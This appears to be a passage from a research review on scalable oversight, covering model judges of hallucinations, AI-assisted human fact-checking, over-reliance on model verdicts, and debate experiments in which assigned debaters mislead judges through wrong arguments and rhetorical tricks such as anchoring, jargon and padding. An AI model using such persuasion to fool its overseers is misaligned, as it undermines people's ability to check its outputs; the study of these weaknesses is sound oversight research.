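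This result means that some of MADISSE's false alarms could be real errors that the annotators overlooked, though someone would have to reread those summaries to find out how many. It doesn't establish that strict judges are usually right. The two researchers had read the models' reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them, and they tended to choose "hallucinated" whenever they saw any sign of inconsistency. They also looked only at disputed cases, so they could not find errors that both models and the original annotators had missed.

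### What a judge must be shown

All the methods in these experiments gave the judge the full source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied what happens when a judge gets less than the full source, or gets other material along with it. They kept the model and its instructions the same and changed only what it could read.

In one example, the answer was that the retrieved passages did not allow an estimate of the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

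Using a stronger model as the judge did not make up for a missing source document. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 fact-checking datasets. Their balanced accuracies were 56.5% to 58.7% without the source document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much to run as the cheapest.

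Extra material can make a model worse at checking summaries. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 632 sentences from news summaries, sometimes with a human-written summary of the same article for reference.

| The judge also saw | Errors caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
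| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

The judge without the article caught most errors because it flagged almost everything. With the article, it could better tell which sentences were sound. Adding the reference summary undid most of this benefit, even though the reference was correct. Kumar and colleagues think the judge compared the two summaries, which is easier than searching an article, and flagged whatever the reference left out. For example, if a person's summary of the trial mentioned only side effects, a judge might reject a correct sentence about pain. The reference did help on questions with a single right answer, where a correct answer should match it.

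The figures in this table come from one judge and one dataset. A small model matched the judge's complaints to the labelled errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. The LLM-AggreFact results do not depend on this kind of matching, because the researchers compared the judge's verdicts directly with human labels.

On summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source document raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, apparently because the judge could not make good use of so much text. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered its balanced accuracy to 66.5%.

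Selecting passages worked better in a test on answers to questions. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest in content to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole text, but it raised about a tenth more false alarms. Requiring it to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms by about 14% and lowered the share of errors found by only half a percentage point.

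A debater who quotes a passage also selects relevant text, so a program that finds the relevant sentences might provide some of debate's benefit with less computation. Nobody seems to have compared the two on summaries. The program could miss a qualification that is far from the claim or worded differently. If the trial report gave the overall result in one section and the differences between dose groups in another, a debate opponent looking for a flaw would have a reason to read both.

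### What current judges still miss

Llama 3 70B missed more than half of the unfaithful summaries in three of the four datasets when it used self-consistency. Newer models can do much better with a single verdict, at least on related tasks. In *HalluPeer*, Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of 20 hallucinations that experts had identified in real peer reviews, and it flagged only 0.3% of the sound material. Qwen3-32B, without special training, found 19 but flagged 29.5% of the sound material. With only 20 hallucinations, the difference between 17 and 19 could be chance, but the difference in false alarms is far too large to be chance.

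When a judge is as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7, debate can correct fewer errors and may overturn more correct verdicts. Assigning opposite verdicts to the debaters helped models that approved too much, but it might only add false alarms for a judge that already catches most errors.

The remaining errors tend to be subtle, like the missing restriction in the trial summary. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that one judge, pplx, found 71% of the hallucinations in a set of model-written answers, but only 42% of those that annotators had marked as subtle. In another test, it found 91% of contradictions created by inserting a new sentence into a document, but only 32% of those created by replacing an existing sentence.

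A second judge of a different kind could find some of these errors. Depending on the type of hallucination, pplx and the general-purpose model GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on the same 4% to 13% of items. At least one of them was right on the rest, but someone would still have to work out which one when they disagreed.

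## How well do non-expert people check facts, and which AI help improves them?

The judges in the last section were models, and most had the source document. A person checking a chatbot's answer often has no such document, so they have to find the evidence themselves.

Non-experts miss many errors when they check facts. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people read medical advice from a chatbot. For chest pain, 79% accepted one piece of accurate advice and 87% accepted another, but only 42% rejected a piece of inaccurate advice. Another 27% accepted the inaccurate advice, and the rest were undecided.

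### Checking sentences against the web

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how AI could help people check facts. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers, one of the researchers, describes this setup as a kind of sandwiching, because the people in the experiment are worse at checking facts than the model, which is worse than the experts.

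The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on examples of human fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations from the results, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A program ran the model 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict among the remaining 33 or so. That verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences.

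The researchers also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They could search the web but had no help from the model. Their individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, but both figures are below the model's. The scoring slightly disadvantaged people because it counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, and the model always chose a verdict.

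### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

A less accurate checker can still improve the result if it does better on some identifiable group of sentences. Jain and colleagues looked for such a group using the model's agreement share. They accepted the model's verdict if the share was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority verdict of the people. With 33 valid samples, for example, at least 21 would have to agree for the model's verdict to be accepted.

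In the next table, the figures for the first row are calculated from the other two.

| Agreement share | Sentences | Model right | People's majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Using people's verdicts instead of the model's for the 280 uncertain sentences fixed about 30 more errors than it introduced, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. This helped because the model's accuracy fell much more than people's on sentences where its samples disagreed.

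The agreement share was a better guide here than in Ding's experiments, where models often agreed on wrong answers to science questions. That may be because this model searched for evidence in each run, so its samples could differ when the evidence was thin or contradictory.

The rule still cannot catch an error that the model makes consistently. About 125 of the model's verdicts with a high agreement share were wrong, and no person would have looked at them. They made up roughly 60% of the errors that remained after routing. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences, although any threshold up to about 0.74 gave some improvement.

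### Evidence helped, but verdicts could mislead

The researchers then tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This was a demanding test because people were already better than the model on those sentences. The researchers compared ten groups averaging 72 people each, with no one in more than one group. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output.

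The table shows the main results for individual people on the 280 uncertain sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from having no help was not statistically significant.

| What people saw | Overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
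| Quotations and reasoning, without a verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

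The 45% figure, calculated from the others in its row, shows what Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. When the model was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict did much worse than people who had no help, despite several warnings that the output could be misleading.

Seeing the model's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy by about 15 points on the 60% of sentences that the model had judged correctly, but lowered it by about 16 points on the other 40%. The gain added 9 points to overall accuracy and the loss took away 6 or 7, so most of the gain was cancelled out. Quotations alone raised accuracy less where the model was right, but didn't lower it where the model was wrong.

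Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations remain useful even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose the model finds the sentence in a trial report saying that pain fell only in the high-dose group, but overlooks "only" and approves the claim that all patients improved. A person who sees just the quotation may notice the word, but adding an explanation of why the claim is accurate gives them a reason to stop reading.

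Telling people how confident the model was did not stop them from following its wrong verdicts too often. The agreement share was at most 0.62 for all these sentences, so the display would have shown the model's confidence as low.

Under-reliance is the opposite problem, in which people reject correct help. It was greatest when they saw only search results or the two opposing outputs, neither of which improved their accuracy even when the model was right. They may have ignored this material.

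The opposing outputs, each with quotations, reasoning and a verdict, were a form of double consultancy. Showing people both outputs removed the over-reliance that a single output caused, but they were significantly less accurate than people who saw only search results and quotations. This was not a strong test of debate, because Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue for a given side, and the two outputs together were twice as long as any other kind of help. Still, the result agrees with the QuALITY experiments, in which quotations helped judges more than arguments did.

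Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In one experiment, anyone who completed at least six ratings and got 80% right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Among people who had no AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the model's errors from 61.4% to 67.1% but hardly changed overall accuracy. People who saw the reasoning and verdict relied on them too much with or without the bonus.

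### The benefit faded with practice

To measure how quotations affect the routing rule, the researchers collected more ratings for each sentence from people who saw the quotations. Their majority verdict was right for 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, compared with 71.3% for people without help. Using these verdicts in the routing rule raised total accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

But some of this improvement probably came from practice. The people without help were taking part for the first time, while the new experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a third round, the researchers compared help with no help again, with about 470 people per condition from the same, more experienced pool. Without help, individual accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The next table shows total accuracy in this round when people judged the uncertain sentences.

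| Help given to people | Total accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the model's 87.7%, but the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output with confidence lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. People who had learned to find evidence themselves had less to gain from the model's searches and could still be misled by its conclusions.

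The people who came back may have improved with practice, or they may have been the better or more motivated ones from the start, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a kind of help tested on beginners may not suit a skilled workforce. The results also depend on how good the model is. A newer model might find better evidence, but there might also be fewer sentences on which people do better than the model.

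### Why did people do well with a chatbot in 2022?

In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people did better with a model's help than either they or the model did alone. This seemed to show that people could oversee a model simply by talking to it, and the researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found a different pattern. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got an MMLU question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They were less likely to be right if they sent more than one message, or if they restarted the conversation to test whether the model would contradict itself. The same was true in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

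Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could work well even for people who can't find errors in the model's arguments. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If they instead accept the model's answers on the rest, and it is right on 65.6% of these, as it was overall, they will score 43% + 57% × 65.6%, or about 80%. That is higher than the 75.4% that participants scored with the model's help.

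The strategy depends on people knowing things the model does not. As models learn more, this happens less often, and accepting every answer works just as well. The strategy also depends on people recognising what they know. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), volunteers and paid workers were only 4% more accurate on claims they considered easy to check, and no more accurate on medium claims than on hard ones.

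The message counts do not prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more errors, so the counts would look similar even if cross-examination had helped a little. On the QuALITY reading questions, the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy. People could not have known the facts of an unfamiliar story, but they had the text and could check some of the model's claims. The reanalysis therefore does not explain their improvement on that task.

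### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they were likely to know little about. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, but could not look anything up elsewhere. The researchers chose the questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. They told participants that it was usually but not always right.

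This is a form of open consultancy in which the judge can ask questions. Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before their conversation.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model's direct answers | 75% |

The first row covers both groups. Talking to the model helped people, but accepting its direct answers would have worked at least as well. Those who saw no arguments did significantly worse than the model, but the difference between the two groups of people was not significant.

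The arguments made people less willing to follow the model. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up 83% confident in the model's answer without the arguments and 74% confident with them. People who had read the arguments were more often right when the model's direct answer was wrong, and not clearly less accurate when it was right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result resembles what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges, which caught more of a model's own errors in open debate than in open consultancy.

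People found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from the information it gave. Most of the rest were due to luck or mistakes, such as someone choosing the opposite of the answer they meant to give. Catching contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or that lies skilfully.

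### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

The second study gave people more time and let them use the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each possible answer was right, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and gave a new estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

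Half the participants also received a list of six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. For each of the 12 wrong answers, a specialist judged how many of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. The average was only 39%, and even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority it was 55%.

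Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, quotes a participant who found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct, though it was wrong.

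Most statements in a wrong answer can be true. Someone checking the trial summary could confirm that the trial had 240 patients, that it tested the drug and that pain fell. Each confirmed fact would make the summary seem more reliable, although none would show which patients improved. Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong.

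Some deference was reasonable, because the participants knew that the model was usually right. But after 20 minutes of research per question, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Paying the last 39 participants an extra $15 for each right answer did not change this, and their confidence in wrong answers also rose.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than anyone in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the answer held back the most able participants. Based on Jain and colleagues' results, one way to find out would be to give people the model's evidence but hide its answer until they have reached their own.

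Neither study tested a debate with replies, and the models they used are now old. Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about stronger methods of oversight, but they argue that experiments should include a condition in which the judge already knows the model's answer, as judges often do in practice. A debate with assigned sides that hides which side the model favours avoids a bias that many real judges would have.

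### Do experts check facts better than laypeople?

These experiments used expert labels as the ground truth. Studies that gave experts and laypeople the same items show that experts sometimes disagree with one another.

In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), ten biomedical experts and nine laypeople each judged about ten medical claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.22 between pairs of experts and 0.24 between laypeople. When each group's verdicts were combined, the two groups agreed much better (0.65), which suggests that much of the disagreement was between individuals rather than between experts and laypeople. The study measured agreement, so it does not show which group was more accurate.

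More experienced evaluators do not always report more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience read the same 70 chatbot answers to questions about medicines. The beginner reported factual errors in 46% of them, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The expert also reported errors in 17% of the answers that physicians had written, compared with 6% and 7% for the other two. The expert may have noticed more errors or been stricter.

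How well crowds do against professional fact-checkers depends on how researchers score them. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) re-examines an earlier study in which panels of laypeople appeared to beat a single fact-checker at judging news. That study compared the panels with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared the single fact-checker with only one other. An average of three varies less than one person's judgment, so it is easier to match. When both were compared with one fact-checker, the lay panels did worse. In another earlier study, a majority vote of 25 laypeople was right 62% of the time, compared with 69% for a single journalist.

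Experts from different fields may also apply different criteria. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of 50 articles about climate science from journalists, scientists, journalism students and freelance workers. The journalists' and scientists' ratings differed partly because the two groups looked for different things. Someone choosing an expert judge therefore has to decide what that judge should assess.

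Even specialists checking claims in their own field can do badly without help. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked researchers with PhD-level expertise to check claims from long, model-written reports on questions the researchers had posed. The claims included 143 hidden tests with known answers. The researchers judged only 60.8% of these correctly, although each had published in the field and their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

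The specialists then saw the verdict and evidence from an AI agent that had searched the literature. When the agent disagreed with them, they had to decide which side had the better evidence. The next table gives the first-round results, with claim counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Specialist at first | Agent | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
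| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the agent's valid corrections and rejected most of its mistakes, which raised their accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 72.7% for the agent alone. After two more rounds with stronger agents, the specialists reached 90.9%. Looking at the claims a second time does not seem to explain the improvement in the first round, because the specialists corrected none of the errors that the agent had also made.

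These figures make the checking look better than it was, because Huang and colleagues had inserted an error into 120 of the 143 test claims, so a checker who rejected every claim would score 84%. The low initial score shows that specialists working alone missed many of the errors, but part of the later rise could come from rejecting more claims, whether or not they contained errors.

Still, the specialists resisted wrong verdicts much better than Jain and colleagues' participants. The specialists had already reached their own verdict and had to compare two sets of reasons. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had also given an estimate before they saw the model's answer, but they knew little about the subjects and had no evidence of their own to compare with it. Knowledge of the field may therefore matter more than committing to an answer first, although no experiment has varied the two separately.

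Experts can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). The revised ratings alone would not have shown most of their doubts.

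Laypeople may also be a poor check on a model because they tend to judge answers the same way it does. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), laypeople agreed with a model judge 80% of the time on answers about diet and mental health, more often than specialists in those fields did. Routing uncertain items to people helps only if they are often right where the model is wrong, which is more likely with specialists in fields like these.

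## Do a judge's prior beliefs and experience change what debate achieves?

The same debate over whether the one-sentence summary of the clinical trial is right could affect different judges differently. A pharmacologist has relevant knowledge, a patient may already be convinced that the drug works, and a former judge of debating competitions has experience with arguments.

Most debate experiments exclude prior beliefs by using questions about stories that no judge has read. Outside experiments, as Recchia and colleagues point out, judges will usually have some view of the question. They may also have a view of the model. A trained evaluator might assume that a model is highly competent because nobody would pay to evaluate a useless one.

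### Judges with mainstream and sceptical views

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave a verdict before and after either following a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioning a single GPT-4o consultant with an assigned answer. The models could cite sources. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

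| Judges | Debate, before and after | Assigned consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |

Debate's lead over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges than among sceptics. Both groups gained about 7 points of accuracy from debate, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. This difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

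Mainstream judges seem to have deferred to a lone consultant more than sceptics did. When a judge had the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges gave up their answer in 60% of sessions, while sceptics did so in 39%. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, both groups changed their minds about three quarters of the time. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic also distrust chatbots. Mainstream judges were misled much less often when an opponent was present, going from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

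The experiment is a weaker test of false beliefs than it appears, because sceptics were nearly as accurate as mainstream judges before they had any help. A person can doubt the official account of the pandemic and still be right about cloth masks. The judges' confidence in their first answer is more informative. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers given with low confidence, 50% of those given with moderate confidence and 33% of those given with more than 70% confidence.

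Debate also improved calibration, though not by enough to make the judges' confidence very useful. Rahman and colleagues measured the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

### False beliefs about unfamiliar science

To test how well debate works against false beliefs, researchers need questions that people have views on and that have known answers. The earlier *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that the prior beliefs of its model judges played a significant role. It could not measure accuracy, because its questions were subjective and had no right answers.

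In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed factual questions about ten scientific and technological developments so that a false general belief would lead to a false specific answer. In one case, participants first said whether humans had built aircraft that could fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s: that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights (true), or that it had funded research into them and lost interest (false). Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft do not exist will tend to choose the false statement. The model defending that statement gave the judge the same argument: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

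In the study, 507 people each saw one debate or consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 made all the arguments, without a hidden text or verified quotations. Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the 80 who questioned an assigned consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Another 232 people followed the same kind of debate and gave individual verdicts before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose by only 8 points, from 51% to 59%. Across all 324 people, the gain was 10 points. The group of 92 had started unusually low, so some of its rise may have been a return to a more typical level. With groups this small, the difference in final accuracy between the 92 debate judges and the 80 consultancy judges could also be due to chance,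 although chance is less likely to explain the difference in how much they improved.

Debate raised the accuracy of people with a true general belief from 61.7% to 70.2%, and that of people with a false one from 20.0% to 44.4%. The misinformed group gained more but was still wrong more often than right.

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit appears to carry over to related questions. They had 89 people follow a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic, for example about a supersonic aircraft accident in 2000. These people were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the debated question. But the experiment was too small to establish whether the benefit transfers. Accuracy on the related questions was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests), and the two groups could still differ substantially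 in either direction, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points.

### Why knowledgeable judges have less to gain

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not assigned them a belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
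| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The models had probably learned many of these facts in training, and a judge who is usually right at the start has more right answers to lose than errors to correct. Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 54 began with the wrong answer, and debate corrected 19 of them (35%). It misled 4 of the 38 who began with the right one (11%). If the same rates held for a judge who began with 85 of 100 answers right, debate would correct about 5 answers and turn about 9 right ones wrong, lowering accuracy to about 81%.

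So a debate can be just as persuasive for the correct answer and still make a better-informed judge less accurate. To avoid this, a model judge has to be harder to mislead than these people were, as GPT-5.2 evidently was. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of debate, since the errors a knowledgeable judge still makes are likely to be harder than average to correct.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. This would explain why the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, who could not have known the hidden stories, gained so much more. It does not explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, which had plenty of errors to correct but may have been too weak to follow the arguments, like the small Gemma judge that Kenton and colleagues tested.

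The paper's title describes how much judges improved, not how accurate they were. Every model in the table was more accurate without a debate than people were after one. For questions like these, asking one of those models directly would be more accurate than having a layperson judge a debate.

### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Both research groups also tried to give models the beliefs of particular people. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human judges in traits including age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. These persona judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, and the human judges scored 70.1%.

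The personas made the judge more accurate but not more like the people it was imitating. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the matching person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their errors were unrelated. The persona judges agreed with people only slightly more often than that, so they reproduced few of the people's own mistakes. Their high score is therefore not evidence that real people with those beliefs would judge well. They may have scored well simply because the prompt made GPT-4o read the debates more carefully.

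Personas did increase agreement in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%. A model given a persona might be a passable substitute for a person who hears one side of an argument, but a poor substitute for a person who hears both.

Carro and colleagues instead assigned their models true or false general beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered in line with the belief it was given, and debate made it do so slightly more often. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Debate was better at correcting other models. With false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Across true and false beliefs combined, accuracy improved significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 10 points, and for GPT-4o, by 7 points.

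We can't easily tell whether a model kept its false belief because the debate failed to persuade it or because it was following its prompt. Unlike a person who believes that supersonic aircraft do not exist, each model had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective. The prompt also told it to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, but Claude Sonnet 4 may have given more weight to the first instruction.

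### Does experience protect a judge from rhetoric?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks could sway human judges and whether experienced judges resisted them better. The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, two models with access to the story accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. The models had to keep to the facts of the story, and the judge read only what the models wrote.

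In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a trick. It might keep returning to the facts in its opening statement so that they framed the whole case (anchoring), rely on a logical fallacy, use professional-sounding jargon, or write more than it needed to. The researchers gave each trick to the accuser of the guilty suspect in some debates and to the accuser of the innocent one in others, so they could separate the effect of the trick from the effect of being right.

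Each of 369 people judged one debate. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it used a trick and 49.7% when its opponent did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side using the trick (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

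The researchers had also selected debates in which the tricks worked on models. Six model judges read each debate with and without the trick. The researchers kept the debate only if the trick won over at least one judge and drove none away. Otherwise, they generated it again. A trick not tested in advance might have a smaller effect, but a debater trying hard to win would presumably also look for tricks that work.

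In the plain debates, however, the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts, slightly more than when it used a trick. Compared with plain debates, the tricks therefore seem to have helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so a moderate benefit to the first speaker could have gone unnoticed.

Judges picked the guilty suspect about 51% of the time, both with and without tricks. The tricks did not change overall accuracy because each side used them equally often. Accuracy this close to chance also means that these judges learned little even from the debates without tricks. The cases were hard because the researchers had chosen as the innocent suspect the one readers of the original story had most often suspected. Because every judge read a debate, the experiment cannot show whether debate was better or worse than no help.

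Liu and colleagues asked participants how much they had judged or taken part in debates, and how familiar they were with detective stories and with the particular trick they had seen. Neither experience nor familiarity was associated with higher accuracy or consistent resistance to the tricks. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them little, but the difference was barely significant.

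Participants gave these ratings themselves, and people who have judged a few school debates may rate themselves as highly as a professional would. The study also did not train anyone to judge. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges belonged to a university debate team and did well, but that study had no group of novices for comparison. Serious practice may therefore still help.

Recognising a trick might be more useful than general experience. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about tricks after the verdict, when people may have been more willing to find fault with the side they had just rejected. Those who correctly identified the side using a trick were also no better at finding the culprit, which is unsurprising because that side was telling the truth half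 the time.

The judges' written explanations suggest another approach, which is to direct judges to the evidence behind each argument before they decide. In one story, a diamond necklace disappeared from a bedroom. Marks from pointed heels in the carpet implicated one guest, but a colonel at the party had coat pockets large enough to hide a necklace. Of the judges who based their decision on physical evidence, 85% picked the right guest, compared with 25% of those who gave other reasons. These figures do not prove that attention to physical evidence made judges more accurate, because citing the heel marks is almost the same as choosing the guest who wore the heels. A better test would direct some judges to the evidence and let the others judge as they like.

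### Separating knowledge, belief and experience

These traits often occur together, so a difference between two groups of judges can have several explanations. In the study of unfamiliar science, people with false general beliefs gained more from debate than people with true ones. The first group might have been more open to argument or had more errors to correct.

The published figures support the second explanation. Of the people with false general beliefs, 36 began with a wrong answer, and debate corrected 13 of them (36%). Of those with true general beliefs, 18 began with a wrong answer, and debate corrected 6 (33%). The false belief made people much more likely to start out wrong, but it did not noticeably change how often debate corrected their errors. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the COVID-19 study, where sceptics and mainstream judges gained equally from debate.

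A judge's confidence in an answer may matter more than the general view behind it. In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected confident judges about half as often as unsure ones. In the study of unfamiliar science, people with low initial confidence also gained about 4 points more, but that difference was not significant.

If this is right, the patient convinced that the drug works will at first be more likely to approve the trial summary. When a debater quotes the sentence about the high-dose group, the patient may change their mind about as readily as anyone else who made the same mistake, unless they were very sure of their answer. The pharmacologist has less to gain from the debate because they will probably have fewer errors to correct. Nothing in these studies suggests that the former debate judge would do better than a novice.

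No experiment has varied two of these traits independently. Researchers cannot easily assign beliefs to people, but they could teach half the judges the relevant facts, give half of each group practice at judging debates with feedback, and record what everyone believed beforehand. This would show whether practice helps people who lack the facts, which is the situation that scalable oversight is meant to address.

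### Can a jury correct its members' errors?

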